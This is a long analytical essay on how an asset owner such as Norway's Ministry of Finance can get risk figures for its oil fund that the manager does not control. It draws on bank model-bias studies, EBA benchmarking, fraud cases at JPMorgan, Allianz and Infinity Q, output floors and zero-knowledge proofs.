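A bank's model might get worse just as its equity falls, so the researchers used a threshold in the rules as a second test. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year faces no penalty, while one with five or more faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. Once a bank expects to be past that threshold, it has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks in this position averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks below the threshold. But the first group has only 24 observations, and banks with poor models would also tend to have many exceptions in both periods, so this test is weaker evidence than the link with equity.

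Value at risk should rise after volatile markets, but it rose less at banks with little equity, which suggests that these banks used their freedom in choosing volatility estimates to report less risk. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on banks' modelling choices by hand and found that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods.

### Identical portfolios, different risks

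The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, runs a yearly exercise that shows how far risk models built in good faith can differ. Its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks that calculated the risk of the same imaginary portfolios, built from shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and credit derivatives.

The EBA measures disagreement as (Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1), where a quarter of the banks' figures are below Q1 and a quarter are above Q3. The table illustrates the EBA's averages with example values of Q1 and Q3 centred on 100.

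| What the banks calculated | Dispersion | Q1 and Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of the equity instruments | 2% | 98 and 102 |
| Value at risk | 14% | 86 and 114 |
| Stressed value at risk, based on a past crisis | 27% | 73 and 127 |
| Capital charge for defaults and downgrades | 43% | 57 and 143 |

The banks agreed closely on the shares' value but much less on their risk. A bank at 114 reports a third more value at risk than a bank at 86 for the same holdings on the same day.

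Much of this variation comes from choices the rules allow. For example, banks may use different lengths of price history, or calculate a ten-day loss directly instead of scaling up a one-day loss. For stressed value at risk, each bank uses its own crisis period, and the figures were closer together among banks that chose 2008–2009. The EBA also recalculated value at risk with a single method, using the daily profits and losses the banks submitted. The differences shrank for most types of asset but did not disappear, so the method explains only part of them.

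Supervisors considered most of the deviations justified, according to EBA (2026). That is reassuring about the banks' competence but less informative about their incentives, since an imaginary portfolio does not directly determine any bank's capital and every bank knows that a regulator will compare the answers. The spread itself is the concern for a mandate's owner, because a manager could cut its reported risk by about a quarter by switching from the methods of a bank at 114 to those of a bank at 86, and large banks already use both.

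The evidence on loans has improved since the German study. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) shows that banks' default estimates for several types of loan have moved closer together since 2015. It also finds that the default estimate a typical bank uses in its accounts is 81 percent of the one it uses for capital for company loans under the most flexible approach, and 63 percent for mortgages.

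Banks' risk estimates for capital are now usually higher than their accounting estimates, partly because regulators require minimum values and safety margins. But banks also have a reason to keep their accounting estimates low, since higher expected losses reduce their profit, so the comparison doesn't prove that the capital estimates are high enough. The improvement followed years of stricter rules and inspections. Regulators have also agreed an output floor, which limits how far models can lower a bank's total capital requirement.

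### JPMorgan's new model

The statistical studies cannot show who changed a number or why. Official investigations of three financial companies can.

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, exceeded its limit on value at risk. Its traders in London had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The office's risk pushed the whole bank over its own limit for several days. Management temporarily raised the bank's limit, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new value-at-risk model that one of its own staff had developed.

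The reported value at risk of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The drop ended the breach of the risk limit, and the traders kept adding to their positions. The bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

The bank's own investigation found that staff had run the new model on spreadsheets, copying data from one to another by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved the result. If a rate rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, the spreadsheet recorded a rise of 4.8 percent instead of 9.5, which made the market look calmer than it was. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67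 million to $129 million.

The bank's model reviewers could have caught this before they approved the model, by running the old and new models on the same day's holdings and refusing approval until somebody explained the difference. A programmer who rebuilt the calculation from its written description would probably have found the wrong formula. The Senate investigators found that the bank's regulator had received reports of the breaches and notice of the new model, but had not followed them up.

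The formula may have been an honest mistake. But if it had doubled the reported risk, the office would have been even further over its limit, and somebody would have looked for the cause at once. Instead it halved the reported risk, which eased the office's problem with the limit and gave the people best placed to notice the error less reason to look for it. Staff check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, so a manager can end up with risk figures that are too low without anyone planning it.

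### AXA Rosenberg's hidden error

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian investment firm, used a computer model to choose shares for its clients. One part of the program estimated risks, and another, the optimiser, used those estimates to choose a portfolio. In 2007, programmers made a mistake in the link between the two. Some risk figures were in decimals and others in percentages, and the program failed to convert them. An optimiser that reads 0.05, meaning 5 percent, as 0.05 percent underestimates that risk by a factor of 100. The firm's optimiser therefore gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as industry or country risks.

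An employee found the error in June 2009. According to the SEC's February 2011 order, a senior official told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not to correct it at that time. The firm blamed its poor results on market volatility and did not tell clients about the error until April 2010. The error had cost clients about $217 million. The firm repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty.

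A client could have suspected a problem without seeing the code. Anyone with the list of holdings could have run it through a different risk model and compared the portfolio's exposure to each industry and country with what the firm had promised. A gap would have given the client a reason to question the firm two years earlier, although it would not have revealed the missing conversion. Inside the firm, the employee who found the error needed to be able to report it to someone who did not answer to the official who wanted it kept quiet.

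### Two Sigma's open database

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, stored the parameters of its trading models in a database that many employees could change. According to the SEC's January 2025 order, Two Sigma employees had recognised this vulnerability by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee changed the parameters of more than a dozen models without authorisation, and the firm made trades for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

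In a separate court case later that year, the SEC alleged that the employee had changed the parameters to increase their own pay. The parameters affected how similar the employee's models were to ones the firm already had, and the firm paid researchers for models that added something new. If the allegation is true, the employee improved a measure the firm relied on without improving what it was supposed to measure, and a manager might do the same with a measure an owner relies on.

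A second risk calculation would probably have missed this, because the trades were ordinary and need not have taken any fund over a limit. A much simpler program would have caught it by comparing the parameters in use each night with the approved ones and reporting any difference to someone outside the research team. For a public fund, the owner's representative could hold the approved copy. An owner who can afford it should want both checks, because recalculating risk from the holdings catches different failures than checking that nobody has altered the model.

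### Why managers might still measure best

The manager knows the portfolio best, which is a good argument for leaving the calculation with them. A fund may own a derivative with unusual terms, or a share that is about to be exchanged for another in a merger. The manager negotiated the contract or follows the merger daily, while an outsider sees one line in a data file and may put the holding in the wrong category. In the German study, the banks' own approved models were good at distinguishing risky borrowers from safe ones, which is much of what a risk model is for.

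An outside calculation can also be cruder, and crude rules distort behaviour too. Before Basel II, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a strong company as for a loan to a weak one, so it could earn more interest on the same capital by lending to the weak one. Regulators introduced the models to remove that incentive. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors' own models would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those as well.

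Consistent measurements can still be inaccurate. In the EBA's latest exercises, the average dispersion was 8 percent for the main component of the regulators' standard formula and 14 percent for value at risk from the banks' own models. Banks that use a common formula should get similar answers, but those answers may all miss the same risk. Outside measurers can also make mistakes, and a dishonest manager may deceive or corrupt them.

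These are good reasons for the manager to run the portfolio with its own model, but weaker reasons to let that model decide whether the manager has kept to its mandate. If the outside measurer misreads a derivative, the manager can point to the contract and ask for a correction. The manager has much less reason to do so when the error understates risk than when it overstates it, so the owner should also ask about cases where the outside figure is lower than the manager's.

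### From banks to a public fund

The staff of a public fund don't have a bank's reason to understate risk. Norges Bank does not need to raise more capital when the oil fund's expected relative volatility rises, and it earns nothing extra by reporting 0.3 instead of 0.4. The fund is also well below its limit. Even if the true figure on 30 June 2026 had been twice the reported 0.3, it would have been less than half of what the Ministry allows. It would be wrong to apply the 20 or 29 percent found at banks to this fund's reports.

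Saving bank capital is only one motive for understating risk. AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma had no bank capital to save and managed other people's money, as a public fund does. Where portfolio managers earn more for beating an index, a low risk figure lets them make larger bets. Staff may also want to avoid having to explain a breach to a parliamentary committee, or sell good investments in a bad market to prevent one.

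The timing of the banks' bias is probably a better guide for funds than its size. Banks understated risk most when they had little capital to spare, and the worst quarter came in the middle of a crisis. A fund's nearest equivalent is a volatile market that pushes its risk towards the limit. The fund's reports could be accurate for twenty years, while its risk was well below the limit, and become unreliable in the month the limit began to bind. If the oil fund then understated its risk by 20 percent, it could run an expected relative volatility of 1.56 percent while reporting 1.25 percent. At the fund's value at the end of 2025, the difference would add about NOK 66 billion to a one-standard-deviation gap from the index.

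Norway's main safeguard is that the Ministry must approve the method for calculating expected relative volatility. The German supervisors also had to approve the banks' models, and often delayed approval until they were satisfied. Behn and colleagues found no general fall in the risk estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new rules. The bias appeared mainly in new loans, where it was harder to see. Approving a method once doesn't ensure that its results stay accurate, particularly if the manager still chooses the data that go into it.

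An owner is also less able than a bank supervisor to notice a problem. Plosser and Santos could identify optimistic banks because several banks had rated the same loan. The Norwegian Ministry receives one risk figure from one manager, for a portfolio that nobody else owns. For a comparison, the Ministry would have to ask someone else to calculate the figure from the same holdings.

For most of the fund this should be fairly easy, because listed shares and government bonds have public prices that any analyst can use. Unlisted property is more like the private companies in the American study, where banks had the most freedom and their estimates varied most with their own needs. Half of the 50 limits depend on appraisals, so a manager who controlled the appraisals could influence more of the compliance table than the size of the property investments suggests.

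## What makes a measurement independent

A measurement's independence depends on who controls each step of the calculation. The Ministry could hire an outside firm to recalculate the oil fund's risk, but if the manager supplied the holdings, chose the model's settings and passed the firm's report on to the Ministry, the result would be largely the manager's own.

### Seven things a manager must not control

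A measurement is independent if the manager controls none of the following:

1. The record of holdings. A manager who supplies the list can leave out a position or misdescribe a contract.
2. The prices. A higher price for one asset raises the value of the fund and changes every limit stated as a share of it.
3. The model code. Somebody who can edit the program can produce any result.
4. The parameters, such as the length of the price history or the assumed correlation between two banks. A small change in one of them can bring a fund back within its limit.
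5. The time of measurement. If the manager knows that somebody will measure the fund's risk on 30 June, it can cut its positions on 29 June and restore them on 1 July.
6. The delivery of the report. A correct figure is useless if the manager can change it before the owner reads it.
7. The measurer's appointment and pay. A firm that the manager can dismiss has a reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

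The manager may know all of these things and should be free to object to them. It can hardly stay within a limit without knowing how the limit will be measured. It will also have to supply some of the information, since a newly signed contract may exist only in its files and the other party's. The measurer then needs a second record, kept by someone other than the manager, that would contradict a false entry.

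A measurement can meet six of these conditions and still be worthless. That happened to some of the clients of Allianz Global Investors.

### Structured Alpha: the right figure, altered on the way

Allianz Global Investors U.S., a subsidiary of the German insurer Allianz, ran 17 funds under the name Structured Alpha. The funds traded options and held more than $11 billion at their peak. Their clients included pension funds for teachers and bus drivers. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* describes how the managers hid the funds' risk from at least 2014 until March 2020.

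Another Allianz company, IDS, wrote a daily risk report on each fund. The reports included stress tests, which estimate how much a fund would lose if the market fell sharply in one day. The managers' pay depended on the funds' performance, and the two most senior earned $13 million each in 2019. IDS staff had no such performance-based pay, and Allianz Global Investors advertised this independence to clients.

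Clients who asked for the reports received them from the managers, who first altered more than 75 of them. The altered reports went to six investors and to four consultants who advised about 35 other investors. In one report, a manager halved a projected loss from 30.82 percent to 15.41 percent. In another, according to the SEC (2022), somebody changed a projected loss of 42.1505489755747 percent to 4.1505489755747 percent by deleting the 2. When markets crashed in March 2020, the funds lost more than $7 billion, including $3.2 billion that clients had originally invested.

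The failure was in how the reports were delivered. IDS could have solved the problem by sending them straight to the clients or by adding a digital signature. A digital signature is a code computed from the file with a secret key that only IDS holds. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if even a single digit in the file has changed.

Clients who compared the forecasts with later results would not have found the fraud, because the managers altered some of the results too. For one investor, the lead manager changed a loss of 18.26 percent on 24 August 2015 to 9.26 percent.

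Several colleagues saw the managers changing numbers. The managers said they were correcting the back office's errors, and the colleagues believed them because the back office did make errors. A measurer's honest mistakes can therefore make dishonest changes look like corrections. Only the measurer should correct its reports, and the owner should be able to see both the original and the corrected versions.

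The company's internal auditors also came close. In 2017 they found outdated risk figures in the marketing material, but they gave the job of reviewing it to product specialists whose pay depended on the funds' performance.

Another part of the scheme would have worked even with perfect delivery. The funds protected themselves against a crash with put options, which pay out when the market falls below a fixed level, the strike. In their marketing material, the funds promised strikes 10 to 25 percent below the market. If an index falls from 100 to 70, a put with a strike of 80 is worth 10 at expiry, while a put with a strike of 55 is worth nothing.

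From late 2015 the funds bought puts with strikes often more than 30 percent below the market, and later sometimes more than 50 percent below, because they were cheaper. The US Department of Justice alleged in its indictment that the lead manager ordered enough of them to pass the stress test used by the company's risk department. An outside firm running the same test would have passed the funds too. Nobody in risk or compliance was assigned to compare the strikes with the promised range, though this requires only a list of positions and a subtraction.

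A court later sentenced all three managers to probation, two of them with home confinement, and they forfeited about $32.6 million in total, according to the SEC (2025).

### Infinity Q: an outside service run by the manager

Infinity Q, a New York investment firm, ran a mutual fund for ordinary savers and a hedge fund for institutions. Both held variance swaps, private contracts that pay according to how strongly a market moves. These swaps have no public price, so someone has to calculate their value. Infinity Q told investors that an independent service did this. FX News Group's *CFTC asks Court to impose $66M fine on Infinity Q founder* identifies the service as Bloomberg's BVAL.

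The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against the firm's founder and chief investment officer, James Velissaris, lists four ways he inflated the values. He edited the code of valuation models, entered inputs he knew were wrong, chose models that could not value the contract, and picked favourable estimates of market volatility. By September 2020 the two funds were overvalued by more than $1 billion. Velissaris later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

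He could do this because the service let customers edit the models it wrote for unusual contracts, which in effect gave him control over what it calculated. Customers could not edit the standard models, but when none of them fitted a contract, the service's engineers wrote a custom model whose code the customer could open and change. A warning at the bottom of the code made customers responsible for ensuring that their inputs matched the contract.

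A single wrong input can change a result substantially even when the service's arithmetic is correct. The buyer of a variance swap receives the market's variance (its volatility squared) minus the square of an agreed strike, multiplied by a sum of money. In a hypothetical swap with a volatility of 20, a strike of 15 and a sum of $10,000, the buyer receives (400 − 225) × $10,000, or $1.75 million. If the manager enters a strike of 10 instead, the service calculates (400 − 100) × $10,000, or $3 million.

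So the manager controlled the code, the parameters and part of the record of holdings, because a derivative's terms determine what the fund owns. The prices may still have reached the fund's administrator unaltered. Scott Lindell, the firm's chief risk officer, told representatives of the mutual fund's board in 2018 that the service sent them there directly. If so, Infinity Q was the reverse of Structured Alpha, because its figures were wrong before they were sent and were not changed on the way.

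The banks on the other side of the swaps had records that would have exposed the fraud. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against Lindell, he compared one bank's values with Infinity Q's in December 2019 and told Velissaris that they differed substantially. Because the banks valued many of the positions lower, they demanded more collateral, and the firm usually paid without defending its own values. In July 2020 a swap expired at $430,000 less than its value the day before. Each time, Lindell accepted Velissaris's assurances. He was also the firm's compliance chief and a part-owner, and received millions of dollars in bonuses and fee shares.

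When the funds' auditor asked for the terms of the swaps, Velissaris provided forged confirmations with the terms changed. A measurer should therefore get a derivative's terms directly from the other party, which has its own copy and usually no interest in making the fund look better.

### Who controls Norway's volatility figure

The Norwegian mandate has Norges Bank determine the method for calculating expected relative volatility and requires the Ministry of Finance to approve it. This rule is in section 4-3 of the 2017 English text and section 3-3 of the current text, which the ministry last amended on 7 November 2025. The two versions differ more on access to data.

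The 2017 text gave the Ministry, and any company or person helping it evaluate the bank, access in machine-readable form to the data behind the public reports. Under the current § 7-1, the bank must give the Ministry and those who assist it whatever data the Ministry requests, in the form it specifies. If the Ministry wants access to data and analysis systems, the bank must also make sure that its supplier contracts give the Ministry direct access. The Ministry could therefore hire a firm to recalculate the figure without changing the mandate.

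| Element | Who controls it for the reported figure |
|---|---|
| Holdings | The bank, though a custodian keeps a separate record of securities |
| Prices | Mostly public markets, with the bank choosing the pricing principles |
| Model code | The bank, using a method the Ministry has approved |
| Parameters | The bank, wherever the approved method leaves a choice |
| Time | The Ministry, which requires half-yearly reports and may ask for more data |
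| Delivery | The bank |
| Appointment and pay | The bank, under special pay rules for staff with control tasks |

The Ministry's approval covers the method, but the clause doesn't specify which changes need a new approval. A longer price history might count as a new method or as a routine update. The bank must also explain any change in its calculation methods and publish figures under the old method for two more years. A similar rule would have made JPMorgan's investment office publish $132 million beside its new figure of $66 million. But under such a rule, the bank still calculates both figures and makes the initial decision about whether a method has changed.

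The Ministry has less control over timing than the table suggests. In 2017 the bank had to report publicly every quarter, but now it has to do so only twice a year, on dates everyone knows. The Ministry decides what data the bank must send for their quarterly meetings, so it could compensate by asking for the holdings on a date the bank could not have prepared for. In May, for example, it could ask for the holdings on 11 March.

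The mandate requires bank staff who prepare advice to the Ministry on investment strategy to be independent of people and units whose results the advice could affect. The clause on market risk has no such requirement, although the bank's other rules on internal control may impose one.

It is harder to find out whether anyone outside the bank recalculates the figure. The Ministry's list of outside reports on Government.no, last updated in February 2025, includes an "independent performance measurement" by the Spaulding Group for each year from 2013 to 2015 and none since. No title on the list mentions a recalculation of expected relative volatility. This is only weak evidence that nobody does one, because the Ministry's staff or the bank's auditor may repeat the calculation without publishing it.

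The Ministry also commissions periodic reviews of the bank's active management, meaning its attempts to beat the index. For the latest review, the first independent one since 2022, it asked Norges Bank itself for analyses and, as IPE reports, appointed two academics from the Norwegian School of Economics. Such reviewers could recalculate the volatility figure for a few past dates, but a check every few years would not reveal a breach in time to act on it.

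### Custodians, depositaries and verifiers

Financial firms already pay outsiders to check parts of what managers report. A custodian bank holds a fund's securities and keeps its own record of them, which the manager can't edit. Many large custodians also sell compliance monitoring, in which they encode a client's limits, check each evening's holdings against them and report any breach. The asset owner can have these reports sent to it directly.

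Compliance monitoring by a custodian has weaknesses for a mandate like Norway's. It normally happens after the trade, and the custodian may know about a private derivative only from what the manager has told it. Norges Bank also invests the oil fund in its own name, so the custodian's client would be the bank. The Ministry would need its own agreement with the custodian before it could count on being the first to hear about a breach.

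EU law goes further and requires investment funds to appoint a depositary, usually a bank, with duties towards the investors. The depositary keeps the securities, monitors the fund's cash and verifies that the fund owns the assets that cannot be held in custody, such as buildings. It must refuse instructions that break the law or the fund's rules. For hedge funds and other alternative funds, it must also monitor compliance with investment restrictions and borrowing limits. If securities in its custody are lost, it generally has to replace them, which gives it a reason to keep accurate records.

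A manager can't act as depositary for its own fund, but it normally chooses the company that does, and the fund pays the fee. The depositary also has to check that the fund's valuation procedures are sound, but it doesn't have to recalculate the values. A dishonest manager with good procedures on paper could therefore satisfy a careless depositary for some time. At Infinity Q, for example, the valuation committee existed on paper but had stopped holding formal meetings. These rules don't apply to the oil fund because a central bank manages it.

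Verification under the Global Investment Performance Standards, a voluntary code for reporting returns, covers even less. An outside verifier tests whether the manager has suitable policies for calculating and presenting returns and has applied them firm-wide. The verifier does not vouch for any particular return unless the manager also orders a separate examination. The Norwegian Ministry requires the bank to calculate returns by these standards. The standards concern past returns, so a clean verification provides no assurance about a risk forecast.

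### The output floor

Bank regulators have found a way to limit the damage from a model they don't control. Under the Basel rules, the capital a bank needs depends on its risk-weighted assets, the total of its loans and other assets with riskier ones counting for more. A bank that uses its own models must also calculate this total with the regulators' standard formula. Once countries have fully phased in the output floor, the figure that counts is

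R = max(M, 0.725 × S)

M is the total from the bank's own models and S is the total from the standard formula. Suppose S is €100 billion and M is €60 billion. The floor is €72.5 billion, so at a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent the bank needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. The bank would gain nothing by adjusting its models until M fell to €50 billion, because it would still need €5.8 billion.

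A fund's owner could use the same formula for expected relative volatility. If the owner's standard model gives 1.60 and the manager's gives 1.10, the fund is measured at the floor of 1.16 (0.725 × 1.60), which is within its limit of 1.25. If the standard model gives 1.80, the floor is 1.305 and the fund is over the limit whatever the manager's model gives. The manager could therefore run a risk of at most 1.72 (1.25 / 0.725) on the owner's model.

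That leaves the manager a good deal of leeway. An owner who wants 1.25 applied strictly can raise the factor to 1, and then the manager's model matters only when it gives the higher figure. A lower factor has the advantage of allowing for legitimate differences between models.

The floor removes the bank's control over the code and parameters of S, but the bank still enters its own holdings and does the calculation. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so a cautious model for one kind of loan can offset an optimistic model for another. An owner could apply a floor to each asset class separately, but this would require more calculations and lead to more arguments.

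### Proving compliance without revealing positions

Most of these arrangements require the manager to show its positions to somebody, and managers have a legitimate reason to object. If other traders learn that a fund is halfway through buying 2 percent of a company, they can buy the shares first and sell them to the fund at a higher price.

In *Risk Assurance for Hedge Funds Using Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2005), the cryptographer Michael Szydlo proposed that a manager publish cryptographic commitments to its holdings and then prove statements about the holdings without revealing them. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can see the number inside, and the manager can't replace it later.

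A common type is the Pedersen commitment. To commit to a number x, the manager picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = gˣhʳ mod p

Here g, h and p are public numbers, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Suppose g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23, and a fund that owns 3 units of one share and 2 of another picks the random numbers 4 and 5. The commitments are 2³ × 3⁴ mod 23, which is 4, and 2² × 3⁵ mod 23, which is 6. Anyone could crack numbers this small, but real systems use numbers too large for any known method to crack on an ordinary computer.

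These commitments are useful because people can calculate with them. Suppose the two shares cost 1 and 2, so the portfolio is worth 3 × 1 + 2 × 2, or 7. An investor who sees only the commitments 4 and 6 can raise each to the power of the matching share's price and multiply the results. That gives 4¹ × 6² mod 23, or 6, a valid commitment to the portfolio's value of 7. The investor still doesn't know that value or how many of each share the portfolio holds.

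The manager now has to prove that the hidden value is at most the limit, say 10:

1. The manager calculates the unused part of the limit, 10 − 7 = 3, and writes it in binary as 011.
2. It publishes a separate commitment to each binary digit.
3. It proves that each commitment contains a 0 or a 1, without revealing which.
4. The investor combines the three commitments, with weights 4, 2 and 1, and the manager proves that they contain the same number as 10 minus the committed value.

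Three binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 7. If the portfolio were worth 12, the unused part would be −2, and no choice of digits would pass step 4. The investor learns only that the value is between 3 and 10. A proof that reveals only that a statement is true is called a zero-knowledge proof.

Any limit on a weighted sum can work this way. Szydlo's examples include a fund's approximate allocation to each sector, its sensitivity to market risks and its value in a hypothetical scenario. The Norwegian ceiling on equities is also such a limit. Shares make up at most 80 percent of the fund when 0.80V − S ≥ 0, where V is the fund's total value and S is the value of its shares, including exposure through derivatives.

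Expected relative volatility is harder, because the formula multiplies secret active weights by each other. The prover can avoid the square root by squaring both sides, which turns the limit of 1.25 percentage points into a′Σa ≤ 0.0125² / 52, or about 0.000003. If the covariance matrix Σ is public, the proof for a portfolio of 7,000 companies has to cover 7,000 multiplications of secret numbers.

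Later methods can handle this kind of calculation. *Bulletproofs* (2018), by Benedikt Bünz and colleagues, covers general calculations, including multiplications. It also shrinks the proof that a number lies within a range, to less than 700 bytes for a number of 64 binary digits.

### Calculating a joint figure from secret inputs

Sometimes the relevant risk is spread over several institutions that don't want to show each other their books. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2012), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, adapted secure multi-party computation to this problem, so that the institutions can calculate a joint result without anyone having to collect the inputs.

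A simple version adds up three secret numbers. Suppose firms A, B and C have exposures of 5, 7 and 9. Each firm splits its number into three random-looking parts whose sum ends in the same two digits as the number (05 for A). It keeps one part and gives one to each of the other firms.

| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's exposure | 31 | 62 | 12 | 05 |
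| B's exposure | 48 | 90 | 69 | 07 |
| C's exposure | 15 | 27 | 67 | 09 |
| Total published | 94 | 79 | 48 | 21 |

Each firm adds up the parts it received and publishes the last two digits of the sum. The three published numbers add up to 221, which ends in 21, the correct total. No firm can work out another's exposure from the parts it holds, though A and B together could subtract their own exposures from 21 to find C's.

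Abbe and colleagues also show how to calculate correlations and measures of concentration, and suggest using the methods to monitor outside managers. For example, three managers working for the same owner could find out whether their combined stake in a company exceeds 10 percent without showing each other their positions. An owner who can already see all three accounts doesn't need this. In *Privacy-Preserving Network Analytics* (2023), Hastings, Falk and Tsoukalas extended the idea to stress tests of financial networks, where one bank's failure can bring down others.

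The method keeps the firms' inputs secret but doesn't ensure that they are true. If A enters 2 instead of 5, the protocol will produce 18 instead of 21 without detecting the false entry.

### Whether the committed holdings are real

Zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness, because a manager can commit to an imaginary portfolio that meets every limit and produce valid proofs about it. The managers at Structured Alpha would probably have tried this, since the lead manager once sent a prospective investor a list of 576 positions after changing 31 of them so that options the fund had sold looked like options it had bought. At Infinity Q, Velissaris could have committed to a swap with the wrong strike and produced a valid proof of its inflated value.

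Szydlo relies partly on deterrence. A manager can't change a commitment later without being detected, so if an auditor opens it and finds a false position, the commitment is evidence of fraud. That is better than an altered spreadsheet of which nobody kept a copy, but it helps only after the fact and only if somebody has the true record to compare with the commitment.

A custodian could provide that record earlier by signing the commitments to the securities it holds. This would prevent the manager from inventing shares or misstating their number, but it would not reveal debts and derivatives that never pass through the custodian. A portfolio that leaves these out can look much safer than it is.

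Bitcoin exchanges pose a similar problem, because they may want to understate what they owe. In *Provisions* (2015), Dagher and colleagues designed a way for an exchange to prove that it owns enough to repay its customers, and for each customer to check that the exchange has included their balance. Each of a fund's trading partners could similarly confirm that the committed portfolio contains its derivatives contract on the right terms. The owner would still need a complete list of the trading partners, because a bank can't report that its contract is missing if nobody asks it to check.

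The proofs also depend on prices and the covariance matrix, Σ. If the manager supplies Σ, it can prove compliance with a limit that its own forecasts have made easy to meet. The owner therefore has to choose the model and the data for the proofs to be useful, just as it would for an ordinary calculation.

For the oil fund, using an outside firm with a duty of confidentiality would be simpler than producing a proof that hides the positions, because the Ministry is already entitled to the data and can pass them on to those who assist it. Members of the Storting and the public can't see the fund's current trades, but a published proof would let them check a limit themselves, provided they trusted whoever had signed for the holdings.

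## Whether an independent risk figure shows the real risk

A risk figure that an outsider calculates honestly, from true holdings and public prices, can still be far from the fund's real risk. The proposal's fifth premise is that the figures track the risk the owner had in mind. For a limit that rests on a forecast, whether that premise holds depends on the estimation formula and on whether the manager took that formula into account when choosing the portfolio.

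### The fund's estimation rules

Norges Bank's Executive Board sets the formulas in *Principles for Risk Management in Norges Bank Investment Management* (NBIM, the bank's investment arm). The expected relative volatility reported to the Ministry uses three years of weekly prices, weighted equally. The expected shortfall reported to the Board uses weekly prices since January 2007 and a confidence level of 97.5 percent. Both rules were worded identically in a 2024 version and in the text on NBIM's website in April 2026.

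The volatility figure uses the most recent three years, or 156 weeks, and gives each week equal weight. The expected shortfall figure uses a history that gains a week every week and never drops old ones. By the end of 2025 that history covered about 990 weeks, so the worst 2.5 percent came to about 25 weeks. The 2008 financial crisis dropped out of the volatility figure long ago, but it will stay in the expected shortfall figure unless the rule changes.

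Equal weights also give expected relative volatility a simple meaning. If the covariance matrix Σ comes straight from the securities' past returns, a′Σa is the variance of the relative returns that today's active weights would have earned over the past 156 weeks. Anyone with the holdings and a price database can replay those weeks and get the same answer as the bank. They can also easily find a portfolio whose relative returns would have varied little over that period.

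### A portfolio with no measured risk

Suppose an index contains four stocks and the estimation rule uses only two weeks of data. A fund holds 5 percentage points more than the index in stocks A and D, and 5 points less in B and C.

| | Active weight | Return, week 1 | Return, week 2 | Return, week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock A | +5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Stock B | −5 | 2% | 0% | −1% |
| Stock C | −5 | 3% | 1% | 0% |
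| Stock D | +5 | 4% | −1% | 2% |
| Fund minus index | | 0 | 0 | +0.4 points |

In each of the first two weeks, the gains and losses on the four positions cancel exactly, so the fund's expected relative volatility at the end of week 2 is zero. It would still be zero if the manager doubled every position. In week 3 the fund beats the index by 0.4 percentage points. It would have trailed by 0.4 points if the signs of the four returns had been reversed.

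The same is possible with any four stocks. To show no risk in this example, the active weights must add up to zero and the relative return must be zero in each of the two weeks. Four weights can always meet these three conditions without all being zero. With 7,000 companies and 156 weeks there are 157 conditions, which leaves at least 6,843 independent ways to depart from the index without any measured risk.

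A real fund could not use all of that freedom. It can take at most a small short position in any company. Among other limits, the Board requires the equity portfolio to overlap with the index by at least 60 percent, and Norges Bank Investment Management reports an overlap of 87.0 percent at the end of 2025. In a portfolio without short positions, a minimum overlap of 60 percent caps the total overweights at 40 percent. This cap does not depend on the forecast, so it holds even when the forecast is badly wrong.

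The manager in the example may have been trying to keep risk down. In *Second Order Risk*, Shepard (2009), a researcher at the risk-model company MSCI Barra, shows how this can lead a manager to underestimate risk. In his simulation, a manager chooses between two assets without knowing that both have a true volatility of 10 percent. The manager observes ten periods of returns and buys whichever asset fluctuated less. Over many runs, the manager's volatility forecast averaged 8.7 percent. An investor who always bought the first asset made errors just as often, but they cancelled out on average.

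In half of the simulations, the two investors held the same asset and had the same data, but the right forecast was different for each. A list of holdings is therefore not enough for an independent measurer, who also needs to know how the manager chose them. Shepard points out that the same kind of bias arises without optimisation software when a person trims positions because the model gives them a high contribution to risk, though it is then harder to quantify.

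### The size of the bias

Suppose a manager spreads money over n securities so as to get the lowest forecast risk for a given expected return, and estimates Σ from T periods of returns. Then, on average,

true volatility / forecast volatility ≈ 1 / (1 − n/T)

Pafka and Kondor (2002), in *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II*, split this error into two parts. They measure risk relative to that of the safest portfolio a manager who knew Σ exactly could build. A manager with only an estimate of Σ forecasts a risk of √(1 − n/T), which is below 1 because the optimiser exploits chance patterns in the data. The portfolio's true risk is 1/√(1 − n/T), which is above 1 because those patterns do not recur and the hedges built on them fail.

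With 50 securities and 156 weeks, the forecast is 0.82 and the true figure is 1.21, so the true risk is 1.47 times the forecast. The table applies this to a manager who uses the Ministry's full limit.

| Securities in the optimisation | Forecast volatility | True volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 3.48 |

The ratio grows without limit as n approaches 156. Above 156, the manager can bring the forecast down to zero, as with the four stocks.

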